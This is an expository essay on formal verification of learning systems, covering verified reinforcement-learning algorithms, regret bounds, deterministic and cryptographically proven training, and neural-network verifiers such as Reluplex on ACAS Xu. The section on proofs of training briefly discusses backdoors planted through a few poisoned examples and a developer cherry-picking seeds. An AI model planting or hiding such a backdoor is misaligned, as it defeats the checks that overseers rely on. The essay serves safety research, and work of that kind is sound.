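In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) came closest to the seL4 method. They specified the main steps of an algorithm for MDPs too large to list state by state, such as a ring of computers where one computer's failure can affect the next. They proved that the algorithm is correct if each step meets its specification, then refined each step into executable code. For the step that solves linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints), they verified a checker that tests each solution rather than verifying the solver itself, much as the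 seL4 team checked GCC's output. They also found what seems to be an oversight in the published algorithm, a definition that left out some of the variables it depends on.

The result is a guarantee that users can evaluate after each run. If the algorithm settles on a final answer, then

(1 − γ) × (largest error in the computed values) ≤ 2γ × (error reported by the program).

With γ = 0.9, the computed values are off by at most 18 times the reported figure.

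These programs plan but do not learn. They receive the probabilities of the MDP as input, so a wrong probability produces a verified plan for the wrong world. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, classes such work as dynamic programming for a related reason: the algorithms involve no randomness. Zhang himself verified two algorithms that learn from experience, linear temporal-difference learning and Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the long-run value of each action a in each state s. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm adds

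α (r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a))

to the estimate, where α is a step size that shrinks over time. Zhang proved in Lean that, with probability 1, the estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy.

Proofs in this field benefit from machine checking. A major convergence result in one peer-reviewed paper was entirely wrong, according to an erratum that Zhang cites. Yang's *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* shows that a widely cited theorem about actor-critic learning, another family of algorithms, is false as commonly stated. The common version omits the condition that certain quantities stay bounded, without which learning can diverge.

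Convergence is a weak specification, though, because a theorem about the limit allows any behaviour over a finite period. A robot could drive badly for a century and still converge afterwards. Zhang expects his framework to yield convergence rates, but he hasn't formalised them.

Regret bounds do constrain finite stretches of a run. In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber list machine-checked regret bounds for UCB and for explore-then-commit, which tries every arm a set number of times and then sticks with the apparent best. As in Certigrad, arithmetic is the obstacle to applying these theorems to running code. *Lean Machine Learning* explains that the verified algorithms operate on real numbers, which a computer cannot represent, and that specifying them with floating-point numbers would make proof impossible because those numbers lack good algebraic properties. The usual remedy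 is to add a proof that rounding changes the result by at most a known amount.

A machine-checked regret theorem can also be vacuous. *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2025) presents a bound for UCB, but in the November 2025 version, the final theorem assumes that every arm, including the best one, has a strictly positive gap to the best arm. The best arm's gap is zero, so no bandit satisfies this assumption. Isabelle accepts the theorem because anything follows from a contradiction. Restricting the assumption to the other arms would remove this contradiction, but a person has to notice the problem. One safeguard is to require a proof that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions.

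*TorchLean* (2026) lets programmers define networks, optimisers and whole training loops in Lean, in a style borrowed from the PyTorch library, and gives supported programs an exact mathematical meaning. This prevents a mismatch like the one between CompCert and the seL4 proof, where a theorem is about a slightly different computation from the one that runs. *AI4SLT* (2026) formalises more of the statistics behind generalisation bounds in the same proof assistant, so those theorems could in principle be applied to training code written in Lean.

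For modern agents, the larger gap is in the mathematics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning has solid foundations when the estimates are stored in a table or computed by a linear function. With a deep neural network instead, convergence is an open problem and successes are specific to each case. Nobody has yet found a comparably strong theorem for the top of a verification chain for deep reinforcement learning.

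### From a correct learner to a safe agent

Even if someone found such a theorem and verified the code down to the processor, the agent's safety would still depend on what the bound measures and what it assumes.

Both kinds of bound concern totals or averages, which can hide the cases that matter most. If one image in 200 contains a person, a network that never reports a person errs on only 0.5% of images and meets a limit of 1%. Designers can prevent this by bounding the error on images that contain people. Very rare failures are still hard to rule out. It takes about 4.6 million independent trials without a failure to conclude, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand robots that each process a million images a day could still fail a thousand times a day.

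Independent data is also hard to get for an agent. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 60,000 of them may carry only as much information as a few hundred separate images. An agent also influences its own data. Once the robot steers itself, it reaches places and angles that were absent from the images collected while a human drove. An attacker can also choose inputs that almost never occur by chance. Zhang's theorem allows each observation to depend on the previous one, but only while a fixed policy gathers the data. If the agent acts on what it has learned, the process that generates the data changes with every update, and Zhang expects this to require major changes to his framework.

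The environment must also belong to the class that the theorem covers. The UCB bound assumes that each arm's average reward never changes. If the arms are routes through the warehouse and one of them floods, an agent with 100,000 good trips along it will keep choosing it for a long time. Q-learning's proof assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next one, but a camera image doesn't show the person behind a shelf. In such cases, the theorems don't apply to the robot. Even when a theorem does apply, regret measures only lost reward, so a low-regret agent may do any amount of harm that the reward doesn't measure.

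Irreversible mistakes cause a more basic difficulty, which better data or a richer class cannot remove. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that look identical. In one environment, the left door gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the right door leads to a state with no reward and no exit. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. If the agent opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret after T rounds is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T in both.

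Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. Under the UCB bound, the agent can try every arm because a bad pull affects only one round. Zhang's theorem assumes that the process is irreducible, meaning it can eventually get from any state-action pair to any other. This holds in a simulator that can be reset, but not in a warehouse, where a robot that has injured someone cannot return to a state from before the injury.

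In 2019 Kosoy proved a regret bound for environments with traps, in which the agent can occasionally hand a decision to an advisor, such as a person. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has some chance of choosing the best action. It covers only finite numbers of states, actions and candidate environments. In the two-door example, the agent would let the advisor choose. The guarantee then depends on the advisor knowing which door is safe, so the advisor's judgement becomes part of the trusted base.

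## Does randomness in training break the chain?

Two training runs with the same code and data usually end with different weights. The algorithm draws random starting values, shuffles the examples and may switch off random parts of the network at each step. Ordinary refinement compares sets of possible behaviours, which helps little here because almost any weights are possible if the draws are unlucky enough. Cryptographers face the same difficulty with software that generates random keys, and they have still built machine-checked chains of proofs. Their proofs either treat the source of randomness as an input or compare how probable behaviours are, rather than just which ones are possible.

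### The seed as an input

Most programs take one short random number, the seed, and use a generator to compute all their other "random" numbers from it. If the seed counts as an input, training is an ordinary function:

weights = Train(data, seed).

Engineers can then prove that code computes this function, just as they would for an operating-system kernel. Chance remains only in the choice of seed and in the theorem at the top of the chain, such as a generalisation bound that fails for a fraction d of random draws. To connect the seed to the theorem, somebody must prove that the generator's output is close enough to random for the theorem to hold.

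Ye, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG*, verified the random number generator in a widely used encryption library. They proved that no efficient program can tell the generator's output from truly random bits, and they linked that theorem through a specification and C code to machine code, all in Coq. Training a network and then testing it is an efficient program. If networks failed the test noticeably more often with this generator than with true randomness, the failures would distinguish the two and contradict the theorem. The trusted base includes the assumptions that the generator starts from a truly random state and that SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, has no hidden weakness.

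The theorem also requires an honest choice of seed. If one seed in 100 produces a bad network, a developer who tries 500 seeds has a 99% chance of finding at least one bad network and can release it. Drawing the seed by public lottery after the developer has committed to the code and data would prevent this.

### Comparing distributions

The alternative is to describe each layer by the probabilities of its outputs. Certigrad's theorem about random gradients describes only their average, but a safety argument needs the whole distribution, since a rare disaster barely changes an average.

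*Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (Li, Aguirre et al., 2025) gives an example in which the implementation and specification have exactly the same output distribution. The specification returns each whole number from 0 to 255 with equal probability. The implementation runs two threads, one picking x from 0 to 7 and the other picking y from 0 to 31, and returns 32x + y. Each result has probability 1/8 × 1/32 = 1/256, as the specification requires.

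The match is often only approximate. Suppose a program picks one of ten images by taking the last decimal digit of a random integer from 0 to 255. The digits 0 to 5 each occur 26 times in 256, and the digits 6 to 9 each occur 25 times. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here that event is "a digit from 0 to 5", which has probability 156/256 instead of the 6/10 it would have under a uniform choice, so the distance is about 0.009.

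These distances add up along a chain. Let F be the event that training produces an unacceptable network, and suppose F has probability at most p in the top description. If the next description is within e₁ of the top one, F has probability at most p + e₁ there. Repeating the argument for each layer gives

P(F in the running code) ≤ p + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

For example, a theorem might show that an idealised algorithm fails with probability at most 0.01. The code might add an error of 0.001 from its sampler for starting weights, 0.002 from stopping a process that in theory never ends, and 0.0005 from slightly uneven shuffling. The running code then fails with probability at most 0.0135, the sum of these four numbers. *Approximations in Probabilistic Programs* (2019) proves bounds on the error from stopping early.

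Errors also add up within a layer, so a sampler that runs a million times can contribute its error a million times. With an error of 0.009 per draw, the bound on the total error exceeds 1 after about 110 draws and is useless. If the program starts from a random 64-bit number instead, a billion draws add less than a billionth to the bound.

Proof assistants can do this bookkeeping. *Game Hopping in Lean* (Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues, 2026) represents a cryptographic proof as a sequence of random systems, each hard to tell from the next, and derives the overall bound from the individual steps. *Error Credits* (2024) lets a program's proof divide the permitted error among its parts.

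Total variation is too strict for the step from exact real numbers to the computer's rounded ones. The computer's draws always land on numbers it can store, but a draw from an exact bell curve has zero probability of doing so, so the distance between the two is 1, the maximum, even if the samplers agree to 15 digits. Li and colleagues use a looser comparison with an error ε and a relation R that defines which pairs of results count as matching. R might require that no weight differ by more than 0.0001. Suppose the idealised algorithm fails with probability at most p, and every unacceptable result of the code matches only unacceptable results of the idealised algorithm. The code then fails with probability at most p + ε, so guaranteeing an error rate of 5% in the code might require proving 4.9% for the idealised algorithm.

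### When the same seed gives different weights

Rounding can also make the result of training depend on more than the data and seed, because the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most networks train, split long sums among thousands of units, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the number of chips and sometimes which unit finishes first. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes, including that some chips round once where others round twice and that different makers' random-number generators produce different numbers from the same seed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can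 make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across different chips or software versions.

The differences start small, but they affect what a model does. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) split a language model with 8 billion weights across four GPUs instead of two and changed nothing else. Some of its next-token predictions changed even before training began. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with the usual 16-bit numbers.

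A proof is still possible with this kind of variation, because a specification can permit every order of addition, just as the lock's specification permits any waiting thread to go next. However, the choices a specification leaves open can interact with random draws. Suppose two threads each toss a fair coin and write the outcome to the same place, so that only the last write counts. If the order is fixed in advance, heads and tails are equally likely. If the order can depend on the tosses, the final value can be heads three times in four. A proof must therefore cover every schedule, including those that depend on the random draws.

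If a training run's arithmetic isn't repeatable, nobody can check the run by repeating it and comparing the weights bit for bit. Several groups have removed this obstacle by accepting slower training. Donaghy and his co-authors trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using operations that add numbers in one fixed order on every type of chip. They published a fingerprint of the training state after each step, so anyone can replay a step on a single machine and compare the fingerprints. Training was five to seven times slower than with ordinary optimised software.

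CertiSum adds less overhead because it avoids rounding instead of fixing the order of addition. The products of 4-bit numbers are whole multiples of a small unit. If the absolute values of the products in a sum total less than 2²⁴ units, the chip can hold every partial sum exactly, so the order doesn't affect the result. A quick check confirms that most results meet this condition, and the system recomputes the others exactly. In tests of 200 training steps, Rhyner and colleagues got identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Each step took 12% to 61% longer at the larger input sizes they tried.

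Developers have their own reasons to want deterministic training. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) reports that software bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt a large training run without being noticed until much later, and it uses bitwise comparison to find the cause. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large language model whose developers built deterministic operations into the whole training system with little loss of speed.

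### Cryptographic proofs of training

Replay requires access to the data and weights, which companies often keep secret. A cryptographic proof of training removes the need for that access. The trainer publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the data and weights without revealing them, and then proves that a stated algorithm produces the committed weights from the committed data. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for models built from decision trees, writes the claim as model = Train(dataset).

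Such a proof covers only one run, unlike a proof in Isabelle or Lean, which covers every run of a program. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. To check a sum of 2ⁿ terms without redoing it, the checker and the trainer go through n short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number, the trainer replies with a simple polynomial, and the remaining problem halves in size. A trainer who claimed a false sum would almost certainly fail one of the checks.

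Producing a proof of training takes far longer than checking it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes per training iteration for Kaizen, a system tested on the image classifier VGG-11. For language models, the practical systems cover fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the billions of original weights fixed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps takes two to four weeks on one GPU. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step on several GPUs, and a laptop can check the proof of the whole run in under a fifth of a second.

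Proving that a language model was trained correctly from scratch is still far from feasible. According to figures that Xia and colleagues compile, proving just the forward pass, the computation of the model's predictions, takes about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. For 400 billion tokens, this would take roughly 5,000 years on one GPU, without proving how the weights change.

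Spot checks take much less computation. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's computer records a signed fingerprint of every update, and a checker replays a random selection. This added at most 19% to the training time of a model with 2 billion weights. The scheme assumes the trainer cannot tamper with the disguised program that signs the record, and random replay is better at catching widespread cheating than a single false step. If the checker replays 1% of steps, it has less than a 1% chance of missing all of 500 false steps, but a 99% chance of missing a lone one. That matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

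All these methods establish the provenance of the weights, but we can't infer from this how the network will behave. If the declared data contain a backdoor, a network trained honestly on them will learn it, and the proof of training will still be valid. Even with clean data, the robot's network may miss a person in dim light. Donaghy and his co-authors acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases, although it lets people inspect the data that could have caused them.

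In a refinement chain, a proof of training shows that the weights are the output of Train(data, seed), so any theorem about what Train produces applies to them. For deep networks, nobody has proved that Train produces a safe agent, and removing every random choice would not supply that proof. The chain therefore fails because it has no useful theorem above this link, not because training is random.

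### Checking the process or the result

Developers of neural networks have the same choice the seL4 team had with its compiler. They can prove the training process correct for every input, as CompCert's developers did for their compiler, or check each result, as the seL4 team did with GCC's output, which is called translation validation. Most work on verifying networks takes the second approach and examines the finished weights.

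One reason to check the weights is that the check takes the same time whether training took a thousand steps or a million. It also means that no one has to trust the training software, the GPUs or the trainer's honesty, as long as the weights that pass are the ones that run. Randomness in training becomes harmless too, because developers can retrain until a network passes. But unlimited retraining is safe only if the check amounts to a proof. If a statistical test wrongly passes a bad network with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one wrong pass can approach 0.02 after 20 attempts.

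In translation validation, the source program is the specification. Checking a trained network requires a specification from somewhere else and a method that can handle the network's size.

Liang and colleagues check a modest specification, which requires a language model to reach a stated score on particular texts. The trainer first commits to the weights. An auditor then picks the texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them, and the trainer proves the score without revealing the weights. At 512 tokens, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof shows that the test score is genuine, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the auditor's texts.

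*Certified but Private* (2026) covers stronger properties on much smaller networks. An existing verifier certifies a property of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The new system then proves that a secret network has this property. For a network with two layers of 20 units, the proof takes 23 seconds, while certification alone takes about a ten-thousandth of a second.

Some properties belong to the process and don't show in the result. Differential privacy is a guarantee that including one person's record in the data barely changes what a randomised algorithm is likely to produce. de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition:

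P(M(t) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(t′) ∈ S),

for all datasets t and t′ that differ in one record and every set S of outputs. If M is a training algorithm, its outputs are weights. The inequality compares two distributions over weights, so no inspection of a single set of weights can establish it. The trainer must add noise correctly during training, and Xia and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that the trainer did so, for networks of up to 11.2 million weights. De Medeiros and colleagues proved in Lean that their code for generating such noise follows the intended distributions exactly. Amazon Web Services uses it in its privacy products.

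### Agents that keep learning

Both approaches assume that training ends. If the warehouse robot keeps learning on the job, each update changes the weights, and a proof about the old weights no longer applies. A single update can change every weight slightly, and that can be enough to reverse a borderline decision.

The simplest remedy is to keep using the old weights until the new ones pass the same check, which works if the check finishes before the agent needs the new weights. Another is to prove the property for a range of weights and reject any update that falls outside it. A third is to prove that the update rule preserves an invariant, as the seL4 proof does for kernel operations. But the invariant would have to be about what the network does, and nobody knows how to state one for deep networks that every useful update preserves.

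Safe policy improvement asks for less: a new policy must be no worse than the current one. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes the method. The agent keeps a set 𝓜 of all environment models that are plausible given its data. It switches from policy π to π′ only if

value of π′ in M ≥ value of π in M, for every M in 𝓜.

Suppose that, across the plausible models, the robot's usual route succeeds on 94% to 96% of trips and a little-used shortcut succeeds on 80% to 99%. The robot must keep to its route, because the shortcut may be worse. If more trips narrow the shortcut's range to between 97% and 99%, the robot may switch.

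If the true environment lies outside 𝓜 with probability at most δ, each update carries that risk, and the risks add up as they do along a chain. With δ = 0.001, the bound on the total risk reaches 1 after a thousand updates and so guarantees nothing. Designers can halve δ at each update to keep the total below a fixed limit, but then every update needs more data than the one before. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same while the data accumulate and that the original policy was acceptable. It protects only what the reward measures. Delgrange notes that it needs a lot of data and doesn't scale beyond small problems, where a table can list every state. Researchers have recently proved similar theorems for deep networks, but without a practical algorithm that uses the learned environment model to choose actions.

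Other methods verify during learning. A shield, for example, blocks actions that a model predicts to be unsafe. According to Delgrange, these methods either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need complete knowledge of how the environment changes, or fail to scale. Delgrange proposes that the agent learn a model of the environment alongside its policy. A verifier would check the policy in that model and continually estimate how far the model may be from reality. When the safety margin became too small, the verifier would reject the update or trigger more data collection. If a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that looks safe only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

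This is a research agenda, and nobody has built the whole system yet. The hardest requirement is a trustworthy estimate of the model's error. Existing estimates assume either that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has explored every state. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns violates the first assumption and rarely meets the second. Certifying the shortcut would require data about it, and unless a simulator or a person can supply them, the robot has to drive there before anyone knows whether the route is safe.

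## Can trained weights be given a specification and proved to meet it?

The weights of a trained network define a function exactly, so they can serve as the lower description in a refinement link. The upper description, a statement of what the function should be, is usually missing. Engineers can write one for some networks, and software can then often prove that the network meets it or find an input on which it fails.

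### Networks with a specification

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. They therefore trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to approximate the table.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write requirements in feet, radians and feet per second. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten such requirements. One is that "clear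 of conflict" must never have the lowest score when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at high speed.

Six of the ten requirements show the range of results:

| Situation and requirement | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
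| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder far away: always "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails | 11 hours |

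Thirty-five networks failed the second requirement because the requirement itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away, and this was judged acceptable. The failure after "weak left" was a real error, because the network's output didn't match the table it was supposed to copy. There had already been some sign of the discrepancy in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left most inputs untried.

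### Splitting into cases

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and passes on max(0, z). The unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing the state of every unit reduces the network to a linear formula, and a standard linear-programming algorithm can then quickly find a violation or show there is none. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰.

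A verifier can skip most of these combinations. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and suppose the task is to prove that y ≤ 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. A quick method is to calculate a range for each unit separately. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which isn't good enough. The verifier then splits on the state of the first unit. If that unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, only the second unit contributes, and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

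Reluplex delays splitting as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming, by temporarily allowing violations of the rule that connects a unit's input to its output. It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and his co-authors often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the states of all the others. The proofs for the first requirement in the table still took 1.5 million splits.

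### Why verification can be slow

Katz and colleagues also showed that finding an input that violates a requirement is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

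- "not a" as 1 − a,
- "a or b or c" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), and
- the number of true clauses as the sum of their outputs.

If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the "or" formula gives 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. If all three are 0, it gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. A puzzle with n clauses therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the network output n. A verifier that could always decide this quickly would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

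A network's inputs can be any real numbers, whereas the puzzle allows only 0 and 1. The published proof tried to keep each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But x = 0.5 also meets this condition, because both terms are then 0. Requiring the sum to equal ε would leave only x = 0 and x = 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this gap and another in the proof, and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete. It remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of inputs, because the difficulty comes from ReLUs whose state is undetermined.

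NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out fast proofs for particular networks.

### From the network to the aircraft

Each of the ten ACAS Xu requirements is about a single output from the network, and none covers collisions, which depend on a sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft move between them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) used a refinement proof to connect requirements on single outputs to collision avoidance.

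Their method starts with a control envelope, a rule that gives the set of permitted actions in each state. Someone first proves, in a logic that handles both programs and differential equations, that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. For example, suppose a car is closing on the car ahead. The gap is p, the closing speed is v and the strongest possible braking is B. The controller chooses a new acceleration a every T seconds. A simple envelope always permits full braking, and permits any other a for which

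vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) < p.

The first two terms are how far the gap shrinks before the next decision, and the third is the braking distance after that. With B = 5 m/s², T = 0.5 s, v = 10 m/s and p = 16 m, the car may hold a steady speed, which needs 15 metres, but may not accelerate at 1 m/s², which needs 16.15 metres. The invariant is v²/(2B) < p, meaning that the car can always brake in time.

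The network then has to satisfy one condition:

if a state satisfies the invariant, the envelope permits the network's action in that state.

A network verifier can check this condition because it involves neither time nor differential equations. If the condition holds, the network refines the envelope and inherits its safety guarantee for a trip of any length. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, and this one contains squares, so Teuber and his co-authors wrote a second tool that divides it into linear pieces and checks each apparent violation against the original formula.

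They applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with 270 ReLUs each. The envelope came from an earlier proof about the same family of collision-avoidance systems. They assumed that the intruder flies level and analysed eight cases, one for each previous advisory. In two of them, "do not climb" and "do not descend", the network's advice never leads to a near-collision from a state that satisfies the invariant. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six cases were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of failing inputs. In one example, the network tells a climbing pilot to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. If the intruder may also climb or descend, even the two safe cases have failures.

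These results leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory, and they hold only if the equations of motion are right. But the link has the same form as the links in seL4, with trained weights as the lower-level description.

### Certificates found by training

This method needs an envelope that somebody has already proved safe. When control theory doesn't supply one, engineers can train a second network to propose the invariant. One kind of proposal is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number V to each state, much as physics assigns an energy to a marble rolling in a bowl. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and must fall at every step:

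V(next state) < V(current state).

If this holds throughout a suitable region, the system stays in the region and settles at the target. For safety alone, a barrier certificate is enough. It defines a set of states that includes every starting state and no dangerous ones, and the system can never leave that set.

The seL4 team had to find its kernel's invariants by hand. Here, training produces candidate invariants and a verifier checks them, so a bad candidate wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

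Results so far are for small systems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve problems about learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. The best tools proved six of the certificates correct and refuted the other six. In another set of 80 problems, about a neural controller that stabilises a simplified quadrotor drone, two tools proved 68 and found counterexamples to 12, while no other tool proved any. Those problems model the drone's physics with a small network trained to imitate the real equations, so the proofs hold for that network but not necessarily for the equations.

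### How large a network can be verified

The same competition tracks progress on larger networks. In 2026, thirteen tools attempted up to 3,618 problems. Three of them solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, many in only a few seconds. Reluplex had taken from seconds to days, and some of its runs did not finish. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate upper and lower bounds for every layer, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, which came second, was written in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

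The winner's results on seven sets of problems show what affects difficulty:

| Network's task | Weights | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Database and video-streaming decisions | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Small images, with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
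| Small images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Photographs, with the network VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, with weights rounded to ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for VGG-16 but left 77 unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, even though the transformers' designers had cut the number of layers to make verification easier. Transformers use a wider variety of nonlinear operations than networks built from ReLUs. The size of the input region also matters. Each VGG-16 problem covers slight changes to a single photograph, while the collision-avoidance proofs of Teuber and colleagues cover almost every state the aircraft could be in. They reported in 2024 that verifying their 270 ReLUs was state of the art for requirements of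 that kind, while tools for small input regions sometimes handled hundreds of thousands.

Physics and engineering provide a proper specification for the power-grid networks. Power flowing into each point of the grid must equal power flowing out, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. The tools prove that the worst violation of these requirements over a range of loads is within a tolerance. This supports Nora Ammann's view that electrical grids are a promising domain for guaranteed-safe AI.

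A result is also only as reliable as the verifier. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum, but only one from the winner. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any competitor. But the designers of that set had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, so it can't expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Isabelle and Lean reduce this risk by passing each proof through a small checker. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar longer-term goal for the competition, which is to require tools to produce a proof whenever they declare a network safe.

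### Why robustness is not correctness

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. A network N is locally robust at an image x if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most δ.

Researchers use robustness because they can state it without defining what the image shows. For the same reason, proving that a network is robust doesn't establish that its answers are right. A network that always answers "no person" is robust at every image. If a network misses a person in image x, a robustness proof shows that it also misses that person in all the neighbouring images.

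Robustness proofs also cover very little of what a robot sees. One set of problems in the competition, designed for indoor robots, considers images from a camera that moves or turns slightly, for example by 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 problems, but a warehouse robot travelling at one metre per second moves 0.01 millimetres in 10 microseconds.

More computing power could extend the proofs to more images, but requiring robustness at every possible image would make the network useless. Any image with a person in it can be changed into one of an empty aisle in steps too small to notice. If no such step may change the network's answer, both images must get the same answer. A useful network must change its answer somewhere between the two, and a specification would have to define where.

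### Concepts nobody has defined

Nobody has a formal definition of "there is a person in the robot's path", which is why people train networks to detect it.

Some researchers use a second network in place of the missing definition of the input images. In one set of competition problems, a generator network produces camera images of a vehicle from a chosen distance and four other numbers that vary the scene, and another network estimates the distance from each image. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every scene in a given range. The best tools solved 20 of 21 such problems, with networks of up to 68 million weights. This method makes the requirement precise, but only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a vehicle in fog, the proof does not cover fog, so the generator becomes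 part of the trusted base.

The safeNLP problems use a similar substitute for language classifiers, such as one that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers took many rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers, and required the classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But a box can contain points that match no sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside it. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

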